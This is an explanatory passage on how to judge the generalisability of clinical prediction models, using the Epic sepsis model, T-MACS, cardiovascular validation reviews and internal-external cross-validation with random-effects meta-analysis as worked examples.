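Defining the outcome differently can change its observed frequency, the c statistic and the calibration slope, even when the predictions stay the same. The best-known example is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, which the software company Epic built into its hospital records system. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The c statistic was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites (*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). Calibration was also poor, and the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis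 (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*).

Epic disputed the findings. The two sides had defined the onset of sepsis differently, and Epic had relied on billing codes. One of the investigators, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, did not think Epic's analysis was wrong, but he considered billing codes too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors order antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect a suspicion they had already acted on.

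Definitions are unlikely to explain all of the variation, because results also differed between external evaluations. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports c statistics from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier external evaluations. The average in the meta-analysis was 0.65, and an estimated 99.7% of the variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance.

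In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which uses a different algorithm and can be adjusted to a hospital's own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The new version did better at every site, with c statistics ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. All four systems had adjusted the new version locally beforehand, so the study cannot show how it would perform without that adjustment.

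The new version still performed differently between health systems. Its scores run from 0 to 100, and one system needed an alert threshold of 14 to detect 60% of sepsis cases, while another needed 37. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many more patients or send far more alerts than it expected. The c statistic was lowest in the two systems that contributed only specialist referral centres, and Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict in complex patients and when it begins in hospital. Case mix probably also contributed. In the two systems with the highest c statistics, half of all encounters lasted about five hours or less, which suggests that many patients were at very low risk and easy to rank below the sick ones.

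### Change over time

All four differences can also arise within a single hospital over time. The average age of its patients may rise, which changes the case mix. More patients may receive a new treatment that lowers the baseline risk, like the drug in the earlier example that halved it. If doctors give the treatment mainly to high-risk patients, it also weakens the relation between the predictors and the outcome. A laboratory may replace its equipment, or a professional body may redefine the disease.

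For example, doctors once treated many heart attacks with clot-dissolving drugs but now more often open the artery with a balloon or a stent. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, argue that it is unsurprising if a model from the earlier period does worse in patients who had the later treatment.

Using a model can change the data. The 2026 sepsis study counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no significant change in how often sepsis occurred after the new version came into use. This is somewhat reassuring, but the hospitals were already using alerts from the old version.

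### Why prognosis and diagnosis may respond differently

In the invented examples, a change in case mix worsened discrimination but did not affect calibration. Van Amsterdam argues that we should expect this when the predictors cause the outcome, as they often do in prognosis, but that calibration worsens and discrimination stays the same when the outcome causes the predictors, as it often does in diagnosis.

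A cause produces its effect through a mechanism, such as the damage diabetes does to arteries. Van Amsterdam defines a shift in case mix as a change in how common the cause is while the mechanism stays the same. How the shift affects a model's performance depends on whether the cause is the predictor or the outcome.

A model might predict a cardiovascular event within 10 years from age and diabetes. Diabetes is a cause of these events and is more common in a diabetes clinic than in a general practice, but a patient of a given age with diabetes should have the same risk in both places. The distribution of the predictors, P(x), therefore changes while the risk given the predictors, P(y|x), stays the same. A model that estimates this risk correctly stays calibrated, but its c statistic changes with the spread of risks among the patients.

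In diagnosis, the disease causes the symptoms and test results, so a shift in case mix is a change in the proportion of patients who have the disease, P(y). The distribution of findings among patients with the disease and among those without it, P(x|y), stays the same. The shift therefore changes calibration but not the c statistic, which compares patients with the disease to patients without it and so depends only on these two distributions.

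For example, suppose that a finding is present in 80% of patients with a disease and in 20% of patients without it:

| Patients with the disease | Risk if the finding is present | Risk if it is absent | c statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, in general practice | 31% | 2.7% | 0.80 |
| 50%, in a hospital | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |

A model from the general practice would rank hospital patients as well as it ranks patients in the practice, but it would predict a 31% risk for patients whose true risk is 80%, because the odds of disease are nine times as high in the hospital for both kinds of patient. The arithmetic is the same as in the case-control study of chest pain, and a new intercept would again correct the predictions.

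Van Amsterdam assumes that populations differ only in how common the cause is and that the mechanism is the same everywhere. For calibration to hold in a new population, the development data must also cover every kind of patient in that population, and the model must give the right risk for each combination of predictor values. This is stricter than requiring the model to be right on average among all the patients who receive a given prediction. For the c statistic to stay the same, both populations need only contain some patients with the outcome and some without it.

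Real models seldom fit either pattern exactly. A diagnostic model often includes age, which can be a cause of the disease but not an effect of it. Some predictors are neither, such as yellow fingertips, which share a cause with gum disease, and van Amsterdam's framework gives no reason to expect either measure to be stable for these. Referral can also break the assumptions. If general practitioners send patients to hospital because of a symptom, that symptom will be more common in hospital than in general practice, both among patients with the disease and among those without it. Reviews of diagnostic tests find that accuracy varies with how common the disease is, as van Amsterdam acknowledges. Referral probably also explains why the prognostic model from a specialist hospital, described earlier, was no longer well calibrated in a general hospital.

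Van Amsterdam used the cardiovascular models collected by Wessler and colleagues to test the theory's prediction that the c statistic varies more between populations for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The variance of the relative change in the c statistic was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models, and those 16 covered 11 models. The data contained no usable figures on calibration, so Van Amsterdam could not use them to test the prediction that calibration is more stable for prognostic models.

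Under this theory, the c statistic of a prognostic model is expected to change in a new hospital, but a marked change in calibration warrants investigation. The reverse holds for a diagnostic model built on symptoms. Van Amsterdam concludes that if neither measure changes, the two populations probably differed very little, so the-validation was an easy test. This does not always follow, because van Amsterdam also describes a case in which two changes in the distribution of risk cancel out and leave the c statistic unchanged.

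### How much performance changes in practice

Wessler and colleagues searched for every published external validation of 1,382 cardiovascular models that appeared between 1990 and March 2015. They found 2,030 validations, but 58% of the models had none. The median c statistic was 0.77 in development and 0.73 in validation. Because a c statistic of 0.5 is no better than chance, they measured each change as a share of the development c statistic's distance above 0.5. The median loss was 11%, equivalent to a fall from 0.77 to 0.74.

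Performance fell more when the development and validation populations differed more. Clinicians compared the two populations in 1,702 cases, looking at setting, eligibility, treatment, period and length of follow-up. The median loss was 3.7% for closely related populations, 9.0% for related ones and 17.2% for distantly related ones. Other factors, such as whether the developers had carried out the validation themselves, explained part of this difference. After adjustment for these factors, the loss was still 9.8 percentage points larger for distantly related populations than for closely related ones (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 18.8).

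Results for a single model could vary widely. One version of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, had c statistics from 0.48 to 0.90 across 94 validations. Chance must account for some of that range, because half of all the validations in the review had 68 outcomes or fewer. The c statistic of CHA2DS2-VASc, a stroke score for people with an irregular heartbeat, rose from 0.61 in development to a median of 0.66 across 45 validations.

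Wessler and colleagues could not tell from published c statistics whether a model had become less accurate or had only been tested on a narrower case mix. Members of the same group therefore obtained patient records from clinical trials and ran 158 validations of 104 models. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) calculated a "model-based" c statistic for each validation, which is the c statistic the model would have in the new patients if all its predictions were correct. It therefore depends only on how spread out the predictions are. If the model-based c statistic is lower than the one from development, the case mix is narrower. If the actual c statistic is lower still, the further drop is due to errors in the model's predictions.

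The median c statistic was 0.76 in development and 0.64 in the trials, with a model-based median of 0.68. Gulati and colleagues estimate that about half of the loss came from narrower case mix and half from the models. Subtracting the medians does not give this split, because some models had no published c statistic from development. For models of heart attack and unstable angina, the median fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the model-based median was 0.71, so nearly all of the loss was due to case mix. Trials admit a narrower range of patients than ordinary care does, so case mix may matter less in a typical hospital.

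Calibration was also worse. The median calibration slope was 0.64, so predictions were generally too extreme, whether from overfitting or because the relations between predictors and outcome had changed. The typical error in a predicted risk was about half the average risk. Correcting only the intercept removed a median of 56% of this error, which suggests that much of it came from differences in baseline risk. Correcting the slope as well removed 93%.

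Errors of this size can lead to worse decisions. Gulati and colleagues calculated net benefit, which weighs the patients a model correctly selects for treatment against those it selects unnecessarily. They tried treatment thresholds from half to twice the average risk, and 91% of the models did worse than treating everyone or treating no one at one or more of these thresholds. Only 8% did worse when the threshold equalled the average risk.

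A model developed in many countries can still perform differently from one to another. *Enhancement of Inpatient Mortality Prognostication With Machine Learning* (2025) describes a model that predicts death in hospital for people with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver). The data came from 115 centres around the world and covered 7,239 patients, 11.1% of whom died. The best version, a random forest, had a c statistic of 0.815 overall, 0.806 in high-income countries, 0.867 in upper-middle-income countries and 0.768 in low-income and lower-middle-income countries.

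The figures do not rise steadily with income, so wealth alone cannot explain them. The upper-middle-income countries may have had a more varied mix of mild and severe cases, or the predictors may have worked better there. Baseline risk also differed. According to MDedge's *Cirrhosis Mortality Prediction Boosted by Machine Learning*, whether a patient was in a high-income country was one of the model's most important predictors. Including it lets the model give different risks to patients with the same test results in richer and poorer countries, which may help calibration. It cannot by itself separate patients within an income group, but a random forest can use it to change how much the other predictors count, which may change how those patients are ranked.

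The developers then applied the model to 28,670 US military veterans with cirrhosis, and the c statistic rose to 0.859. These patients were less ill. Only 4% died, and their median score on a standard scale of liver disease severity was 15, compared with 25 in the development data. Also, 96% were men. A liver specialist not involved in the study told MDedge that the veterans differed from the patients at her hospital, and that she wanted to see the model tested in academic centres that perform many liver transplants.

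## Which claims of generalisability does a development study justify?

A development paper usually ends with a claim about where the model will work. Case mix, baseline risk, predictor effects and measurement can all differ between populations, so the claim should cover only those that the data represent, unless the developers state the assumptions needed to extend it.

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
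|---|---|
| Performance in the records used to fit the model | Almost none |
| Bootstrapping or cross-validation that repeats every modelling step | Performance in new patients from the development population |
| A random part of the data, held back for testing | The same claim, based on fewer patients |
| Data from another place or period | Performance in that place or period |
| Data from many places, with a result for each | Performance across places of that kind, and how much it varies |
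| Results weighted to resemble an untested population | Performance there, if a stated assumption holds |

### Claims about the development population

Developers can allow for optimism by resampling all the data or by holding some back for testing. Collins and colleagues compared the two approaches using CRASH-2, the trauma trial described earlier, in which 3,089 of 20,207 patients died within 28 days.

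They drew 500 samples at each of several sizes, from 200 patients to 10,000. In each sample they built a model from all the patients and corrected its c statistic by bootstrapping. They also built a model from a random 70% and tested it on the other 30%. Their benchmark was 0.815, the c statistic of a model built from the whole trial. In small samples, bootstrapping came closest to the benchmark. The split gave c statistics that were too low on average and varied widely, and holding back only 10% of patients made them vary even more. In very large samples all the methods agreed, so splitting had no advantage there either.

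A sample of 200 leaves 140 patients for building the model and 60 for testing it, about nine of whom would have died. A c statistic of 0.80 based on nine deaths and 51 survivors has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.62 to 0.98. The average, by contrast, is low because a model built from 140 patients, with ten noise variables among its 14 predictors, really is worse than one built from thousands.

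Camacho (2025), in *A Set of Rules for Model Validation*, warns against using all the data to choose the predictors before setting aside the test patients. This common mistake in internal validation lets the test patients influence the model.

### Why a random split adds nothing about other populations

Authors often describe the patients they held back for testing as an "independent" sample. Collins and colleagues call this a misnomer, because these patients come from the same source as those used to develop the model. As Camacho puts it, the test data are independent only of what analysts do after the split. The two sets still share everything that happened before the split, including how patients entered the records.

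In the earlier example, 18% of the admitted chest-pain patients who were not sweating had a heart attack, compared with 5% of all chest-pain patients who arrived without sweating. In a random 30% of the admitted patients, the risk among those not sweating would also be about 18%, so the model would look well calibrated.

In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues describe a deep-learning model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays. It had a c statistic of 0.78 in a random test set of 5,970 images. The c statistic fell to 0.67 when researchers matched patients with and without fractures on age, gender, body mass index, recent falls and pain. It fell to 0.52, which is close to chance, when they also matched on hospital factors such as the scanner and the priority of the order. The model had apparently picked up signs of how the hospital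 handled each patient. Those signs were present in both the training and test sets, so the random split could not reveal that the model relied on them. A hospital with different scanners would have little reason to expect a c statistic of 0.78.

Splitting by time or place provides some evidence about another population, but only about the one period or place held back. With a split by time, developers must also either build the model from patients in the earlier period, whose care may be out of date, or test it on them. Camacho advises leaving a gap between the two periods as long as the model will run without an update. Internal-external cross-validation, which leaves out each cluster in turn, gives a result for every place and still uses all the data for the final model.

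### Targeted validation and the chest-pain model

Targeted validation means estimating performance in the population and setting where people will use the model. Sperrin and colleagues, who proposed the term, want researchers to name that target before looking for data that match it. Their example is T-MACS, whose results are useful for some targets and nearly irrelevant to others.

The developers built T-MACS using data from 703 patients who came to Manchester Royal Infirmary in 2006 and 2007. Its cross-validated c statistic was 0.94. In 1,459 patients from three later studies it was about 0.90, and some 40% of those patients fell below the 2% threshold for immediate discharge. The later patients included 806 from Poole, on the south coast of England, so the pooled results are not specific to Manchester. Sperrin and colleagues nevertheless treat them as evidence from other Manchester hospitals,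 which would match a plan to use the model across Greater Manchester.

The patients have changed even in Manchester. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department* (Reynard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports that 6.9% of the first 1,033 patients treated using T-MACS had a heart attack, compared with 18.5% in the development sample. The 2006–2007 data alone are therefore weak support for a claim about Manchester today. The lower rate does not prove that the predictions are now too high, because the newer patients may also have lower predicted risks. Reynard and colleagues expected calibration to drift and planned to check it in about 14,000 visits to three hospitals in north-west England.

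According to Sperrin and colleagues, the model would need to be tested separately at a London hospital because the target population there is different. To assess the model for the UK as a whole, researchers would need results from many hospitals. If its performance varied little between them, researchers could have some confidence in how it would perform at hospitals that had not taken part.

The closest evidence comes from *Comparison of four decision aids for the early diagnosis of acute coronary* (2020), a study of 14 emergency departments in England. T-MACS had a sensitivity of 99.2%, so it ruled out fewer than 1% of the patients who were having heart attacks, and it identified 46% of all patients for early discharge. JournalFeed's *ACS Championship Preview*, a review for emergency doctors, cautions that the creator of T-MACS led the study. The pooled figures support a claim about English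 emergency departments on average, but the model could still do badly in one department. Because the figures concern a single threshold, they also do not show whether patients with a predicted risk of 20% really have a 20% risk.

The UK results are of little use for Australia and New Zealand, but the model has been tested there directly. *Validating the Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes (MACS) and Troponin-only Manchester Acute Coronary Syndromes* (Greenslade, Nayer and colleagues, 2017) tested it on 1,244 patients in Brisbane and Christchurch. The c statistic was 0.89, and the model wrongly ruled out only one of the 114 patients who had heart attacks. However, it overestimated risk at every level and ruled out only 19.8% of patients, about half the proportion in the UK.

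At least three of the causes discussed earlier could have contributed:

- Only 9.2% of the patients had a heart attack, half the proportion in the development sample.
- The outcome was narrower. T-MACS predicts deaths and procedures to restore blood flow as well as heart attacks, but Greenslade and colleagues checked its calibration against heart attacks, counting only emergency procedures. This would make the predictions look too high even if they were right.
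- Staff recorded sweating that patients reported, whereas the UK doctors had recorded sweating they observed. In the equation that Reynard and colleagues give, sweating alone puts the risk at about 6%, even with a troponin of zero. Every patient who mentioned it was therefore above the 2% threshold.

Greenslade and colleagues conclude that the risk categories are useful but that doctors should not rely on the percentages until someone recalibrates the model locally. Their data support the claim that the model can help rule out heart attacks in these two departments, but contradict the claim that its predicted risks are accurate there.

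A new use can also require a new test, even in the same region. NIHR's *Decision aids quickly and accurately rule out heart attack for almost half*, a summary from the UK's public funder of health research, describes plans to try T-MACS in ambulances. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Novel Point of Care High‐Sensitivity Troponin Assay*, paramedics recorded the electrocardiogram as "normal" or "abnormal", while the original model requires a judgement of whether it shows acute signs of poor blood supply to the heart. In the model's equation, a positive answer gives a risk of at least 4.5%, so if "abnormal" counts as positive, a patient with a harmless abnormality could not fall below the threshold. Results from the emergency department do not show how often that would happen.

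### When might internal validation be enough?

If Manchester's hospitals want a model for their own patients, and the development data come from those patients, a test in London answers a different question. Sperrin and colleagues conclude that sound internal validation may then be sufficient, and that the lack of any external validation "is not a concern". Collins and colleagues similarly write that an immediate external validation "might not even be needed". Between them, the two papers attach several conditions:

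- The development data represent the target population and setting, including how staff measure the predictors and the outcome.
- The sample is large enough, and the developers have kept overfitting to a minimum.
- Bootstrapping or cross-validation repeats every modelling step, and the reported performance includes the correction for optimism.
- The developers also examine performance in subgroups, such as different periods or demographic groups.

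T-MACS would probably not meet these conditions. Only 157 of its 703 development patients had the outcome. The developers had also chosen most of its predictors using data from the same patients, for an earlier version that used a second blood test. Unless the cross-validation repeated this predictor selection, the c statistic of 0.94 is still somewhat optimistic.

This conclusion conflicts with the policy of some journals, which refuse to publish a development study without an external validation. Collins and colleagues call that policy outdated and say it encourages authors to use whatever small or unsuitable dataset is available. Van Calster and colleagues question it too, because authors may report only a favourable result from one setting. Yet they recommend a local validation study before any hospital starts using a model, and make no exception for the hospital that supplied the data.

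That caution is justified for two reasons. First, internal validation cannot detect an error that affects all the records. If a hospital's database omits heart attacks that other hospitals treated, every bootstrap sample omits them too. Second, a model's performance can change over time. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for kidney injury that researchers built from 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals and followed in the same hospital system until 2012. The c statistic stayed at about 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated risk as the frequency of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

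Sperrin and colleagues acknowledge that a gap in time is always present. Their argument is therefore a stronger case against testing a model in irrelevant hospitals than for using a model without checking it on recent local patients. Collins and colleagues think that most models need evaluation in new data, because development samples are often too small or unrepresentative of the target population.

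### Measuring a validation gap

Sometimes the target hospital has no usable data on outcomes. If Hospital B is in this position and researchers have tested the model only in Hospital C, the difference between the two hospitals' populations is a validation gap. A team can describe this gap by comparing the hospitals' settings, eligibility criteria and case mix. With individual records from both hospitals, the team can also measure the gap.

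Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, devised a method for comparing a development sample with a validation sample:

1. Combine the two samples and label each record with the sample it came from.
2. Fit a logistic regression that predicts this label from the original model's predictors and outcome. This is the membership model.
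3. Calculate the membership model's c statistic. A value of 0.5 means that it cannot tell the two samples apart, and a value near 1 means that they hardly overlap.
4. Calculate the original model's linear predictor for everyone, and compare its mean and standard deviation in the two samples. A larger standard deviation should raise the original model's c statistic, and a different mean suggests that the outcome will be more or less common.
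5. Test the original model in the validation sample, and interpret the result in light of these differences.

The same steps can compare Hospital C with Hospital B. If Hospital B has no outcome data, the team has to leave the outcome out of the membership model, which then cannot detect a difference in baseline risk.

Debray and colleagues applied the method to a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis, developed in 1,295 primary care patients. The model had eight predictors, including a blood test for D-dimer, a substance that forms when clots break down.

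| Sample | Patients with a clot | Membership c statistic | Model's c statistic | Calibration-in-the-large | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 22% | – | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
| Validation 1, primary care | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | −0.52 | 0.90 |
| Validation 2, primary care | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | −0.05 | 0.88 |
| Validation 3, hospital care | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.64 | 1.12 |

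The model overestimated risk in the first validation sample, even though that sample was almost indistinguishable from the development sample. A calibration-in-the-large of −0.52 means that the predicted odds were about 1.7 times too high, so patients with a predicted risk of 22% had a true risk of around 14%. The mean linear predictor was nearly the same in both samples (−1.72 and −1.75), which suggests a lower baseline risk rather than a different case mix. The predictions were right on average in the second validation sample, although it differed most from the development sample. A membership model can therefore measure how demanding a validation was, but it cannot replace the validation itself.

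Debray and colleagues note that the method also misses differences in characteristics that the model does not include, and they think such differences affected the third sample. They ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor, because few outside researchers can obtain the original records.

### Reweighting the validation sample

Once a team has measured a gap, it can try to adjust for it by giving more weight to the patients in the validation sample who are most typical of the target population. Suppose that 30% of patients in Hospital C have a history of heart disease, compared with 60% in Hospital B, and that the model performs as follows in Hospital C:

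| | Average predicted risk | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| No history of heart disease | 5% | 5% |
| History of heart disease | 15% | 20% |
| All patients in Hospital C | 8% | 9.5% |
| Weighted to match Hospital B | 11% | 14% |

The last row comes from giving each patient with a history a weight of 0.6/0.3, or 2, and every other patient a weight of 0.4/0.7, or 0.57. The underestimate doubles, from 1.5 percentage points to 3. This result depends on the assumption that patients in each group have the same predicted and observed risks in both hospitals, and the team cannot check the observed risks without outcomes from Hospital B. The team can average the groups' predicted and observed risks in this way, but not their c statistics, because the c statistic also depends on comparisons between patients in different groups. The team has to weight individual patients to estimate it.

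Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, measure each patient's similarity to the development data with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a patient's record into a few numbers and reconstructs the record from them. Because the autoencoder is trained only on the development data, a larger reconstruction error indicates a patient less like those in that data. Developers could train the autoencoder once and share it without sharing the records, whereas an ordinary membership model needs the development records for every new comparison.

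The researchers tried it on 10,693 patients from five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. Of these patients, 3.3% died within 30 days. The researchers built a logistic model using data from four hospitals, tested it in the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test hospital once. They measured performance with the Brier score.

The score differed from the one in internal validation for four of the five hospitals. When the researchers weighted each hospital's patients to resemble the development data, the difference shrank or disappeared for three of the four, which suggests that case mix had caused most of it. The difference remained for Hospital 5, where 2.7% of patients died, compared with 3.4% in the other hospitals. Weighting raised the figure only to 2.8%. Azizmalayeri and colleagues think that patients with the same predictor values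 may have had a different risk in Hospital 5, which weights based on predictors cannot correct.

They also divided each hospital's patients into those who resembled the development data and those who did not. The Brier score was markedly worse for the dissimilar patients in all five hospitals. This difference is hard to interpret because the Brier score depends on how common the outcome is. If everyone in a group had the same risk of death and the model predicted it correctly, the score would be 0.029 at 3% mortality and 0.056 at 6%. If the dissimilar patients were also sicker, their score would be worse even if the model was equally accurate for them. The c statistic also differed between the groups, but the study does not report calibration for either.

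The argument for autoencoders over membership models is based on simulated data with two variables, in which logistic regression sometimes rated distant points as more similar than near ones. A membership model with nonlinear terms and interactions might do better than this simple version. With either method, the team must still decide how dissimilar a patient must be before a prediction for them is unsafe.

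### Is any model ever "validated"?

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Because patients and measurements vary between places and over time, they regard a single external validation as evidence of how a model performs only in that place and at that time.

One example is a model for death in hospital from covid-19, which researchers tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. The pooled c statistic was 0.77. The 95% prediction interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so a new hospital might have about a quarter of the predicted deaths or nearly twice as many. A team that had tested the model in only one of these cohorts could have concluded that it was well calibrated, or that it predicted far too many or far too few deaths.

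Another example is EuroSCORE, a heart surgery model, which was applied to 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland. In 2001 its average predicted mortality was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 predicted mortality had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The c statistic did not decline steadily, so anyone who had called the model "validated" because of its discrimination would have missed the growing overprediction.

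Researchers sometimes declare a model validated if its c statistic exceeds 0.7 or 0.8, or if the confidence interval in the new data includes the c statistic from development. Van Calster and colleagues find no scientific basis for such rules. The second rule is easier for small studies to meet, because their wider intervals are more likely to include the development value.

Taken literally, the argument applies however many tests a model has passed, because no finite set of tests can guarantee how it will perform in the next hospital. Van Calster and colleagues accept that good results in dozens of varied settings would be reassuring, and Collins and colleagues agree that each favourable test makes success elsewhere more likely. The objection is to treating "validated" as a permanent property of a model. Sperrin and colleagues would keep the word but require authors to say which population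 and setting the model is "validated for".

### Overclaims and justified versions

The justified sentences below name the patients, the place and the measure of performance. Where a claim goes beyond the data, they also state the assumption it relies on.

| Overclaim | Justified version |
|---|---|
| "Our model predicts muscle injuries in professional footballers." | "For outfield players at this club between 2013 and 2018, the c-index was 0.59 after correction for optimism. We have not tested the model at other clubs." |
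| "We validated the model in an independent cohort." | "We tested the model in a random 30% of patients from the same hospital. The results apply to similar patients at that hospital and give no evidence about others." |
| "T-MACS works in UK hospitals." | "Across 14 emergency departments in England, T-MACS had a pooled sensitivity of 99.2%. This figure does not show how performance varies between departments." |
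| "International studies have validated T-MACS." | "In Brisbane and Christchurch, T-MACS ruled out one of 114 patients with heart attacks but overestimated risk. Hospitals there should recalibrate it before using the percentages." |
| "The model will perform equally well in Hospital B." | "We weighted Hospital C's patients to match Hospital B's on history of heart disease. We expect an average predicted risk of 11% and an observed frequency of 14%, provided that patients with the same history have the same predicted and observed risks in both hospitals." |

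## How can generalisability be examined while a model is being developed?

To show that a model works across many hospitals, developers need a separate result from each one. They can often get these results before the model is finished, because many datasets combine records from several hospitals, regions, countries or earlier studies, each of which statisticians call a cluster. Patients in one cluster share staff, laboratory and referral habits, so they tend to resemble each other more than patients elsewhere. Internal-external cross-validation uses these clusters to estimate how a model would perform in a cluster whose data were not used to build it.

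### The procedure

1. Choose the clusters. They should differ in the same way as the places where people will use the model: hospitals if the model is for new hospitals, countries if it is for new countries.
2. Leave out one cluster.
3. Build a model from the patients in all the other clusters, repeating every modelling step, including filling in missing values and selecting predictors.
4. Apply this model to the omitted cluster. Record its c statistic, calibration-in-the-large and calibration slope, each with a standard error.
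5. Put the cluster back, leave out the next one, and continue until each has been out once.
6. Combine the results in a random-effects meta-analysis, which estimates the average performance and how much the true performance varies between clusters.
7. Build the final model from all the patients in all the clusters.

With eight hospitals, the team builds eight models only for testing, each from seven hospitals, and a ninth from all eight for clinicians to use. The test results therefore describe the final model only indirectly, on the assumption that a model built from eight hospitals performs much like one built from seven.

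Ordinary cross-validation also leaves out each part of the data in turn, but it divides patients at random. Like a single random split, it therefore gives no evidence about how the model would perform in other hospitals.

Researchers often do only part of step 3. TRIPOD-Cluster is a 19-item reporting guideline for prediction models that use clustered data. In *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, their paper on this guideline, Debray, Collins and colleagues (2023) explain that every part of model building should be repeated within the loop. Selecting the predictors from all the data beforehand makes the results too optimistic, as it does in internal validation.

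### Why leave out every cluster in turn?

Suppose the team leaves out each of the eight hospitals in turn and gets these calibration slopes: 0.74, 0.84, 0.92, 0.97, 1.03, 1.08, 1.16 and 1.26. As with the covid-19 model tested in 24 cohorts, a team that held back only one hospital could have reached very different conclusions about calibration, depending on which hospital it chose.

Holding back one region also excludes its patients from the data used to build the final model, which is a particular loss if they differ from everyone else. Holding back one period has the same drawback, as well as the problem of out-of-date records described earlier. Collins and colleagues add that a team can try several splits and report the one on which the model performs best.

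They accept holding back one or more regions when the dataset is very large and the model takes too long to rebuild many times. For databases with hundreds of general practices, Riley and colleagues suggest holding back 20 or more, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of populations. Unlike a single region, 20 practices would show how much the model's performance varies.

### The average and the range for a new cluster

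The eight slopes differ partly by chance, because each hospital has a limited number of patients, and partly because the model really does perform differently. The between-cluster standard deviation, τ, measures only the real differences. Let θᵢ be the estimate from cluster i, sᵢ its standard error and k the number of clusters. The pooled estimate is a weighted average:

pooled estimate = Σwᵢθᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (sᵢ² + τ²)

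standard error (SE) = 1 / √(Σwᵢ)

A common way to estimate τ compares the observed scatter with the scatter that chance alone would produce:

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)] / [Σvᵢ − Σvᵢ² / Σvᵢ], where vᵢ = 1/sᵢ² and Q = Σvᵢ(θᵢ − m)²

Here m is the average of the estimates weighted by vᵢ, and a negative result counts as zero. If every cluster has the same standard error s, the formula reduces to the variance of the estimates minus s². Software often estimates the same quantity with a more elaborate method, restricted maximum likelihood.

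The two 95% intervals are:

confidence interval = pooled estimate ± 1.96 × SE

prediction interval = pooled estimate ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The multiplier t comes from the t distribution with k − 2 degrees of freedom. It is larger than 1.96 because a small number of clusters gives only a rough estimate of τ.

If each of the eight slopes has a standard error of 0.08, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The variance of the slopes is 0.029. Subtracting 0.08², or 0.0064, leaves about 0.0225, so τ is 0.15.
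2. The hospitals have equal weights, so the pooled slope is their plain average, 1.0, with a standard error of 0.06.
3. The confidence interval is 1.0 ± 1.96 × 0.06, or 0.88 to 1.12.
4. With 6 degrees of freedom t is 2.45, and √(0.15² + 0.06²) is 0.162. The prediction interval is 1.0 ± 0.40, or 0.60 to 1.40.

The confidence interval is for the average slope across hospitals of this kind, while a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model needs the prediction interval, which is for the slope in one new hospital. Suppose the model is right for patients with a 10% risk. If the slope in the new hospital is 0.60, a patient with a predicted risk of 40% has a true risk of 25%. If the slope is 1.40, the true risk is 58%.

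In a large dataset, the confidence interval for a model's average performance can be very narrow while the prediction interval for its performance in a new setting stays wide. When Riley and colleagues analysed the cardiovascular model QRISK2 in 364 general practices, the average c statistic was 0.83, with a confidence interval of 0.826 to 0.833, but the prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

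Many papers instead report I², the share of the variation between estimates that is due to real differences rather than chance. In the example, I² is 78%. If every hospital had 100 times as many patients, I² would rise to 99.7%, although τ would still be 0.15 and the model would transfer just as well. Riley and colleagues therefore prefer the prediction interval.

The prediction interval assumes that the true values follow a normal distribution and that the new hospital could have been one of the original set. To make normality more plausible, analysts usually convert c statistics to log odds, and ratios of observed to expected cases to logarithms, before pooling them.

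### The ISARIC 4C model for covid-19

In *Development and validation of the ISARIC 4C Deterioration model*, Gupta, Harrison and colleagues (2021) studied 74,944 adults with confirmed or suspected covid-19 in 260 hospitals in England, Scotland and Wales. Their model uses 11 predictors, including age, oxygen saturation and breathing rate, to estimate the risk that a patient will die, need ventilatory support or enter a high-dependency or intensive care unit. At least one of these outcomes occurred in 43% of patients with a known outcome.

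Gupta and colleagues grouped the hospitals into nine National Health Service regions. They used data from eight regions, with 66,705 patients, for internal-external cross-validation. They then built the final model from the same eight regions and tested it in the ninth, London.

| Measure | Range across eight regions | Pooled estimate (95% confidence interval) | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| c statistic | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.76 (0.75 to 0.77) | 0.77 |
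| Calibration slope | 0.95 to 1.06 | 0.99 (0.97 to 1.02) | 0.96 |
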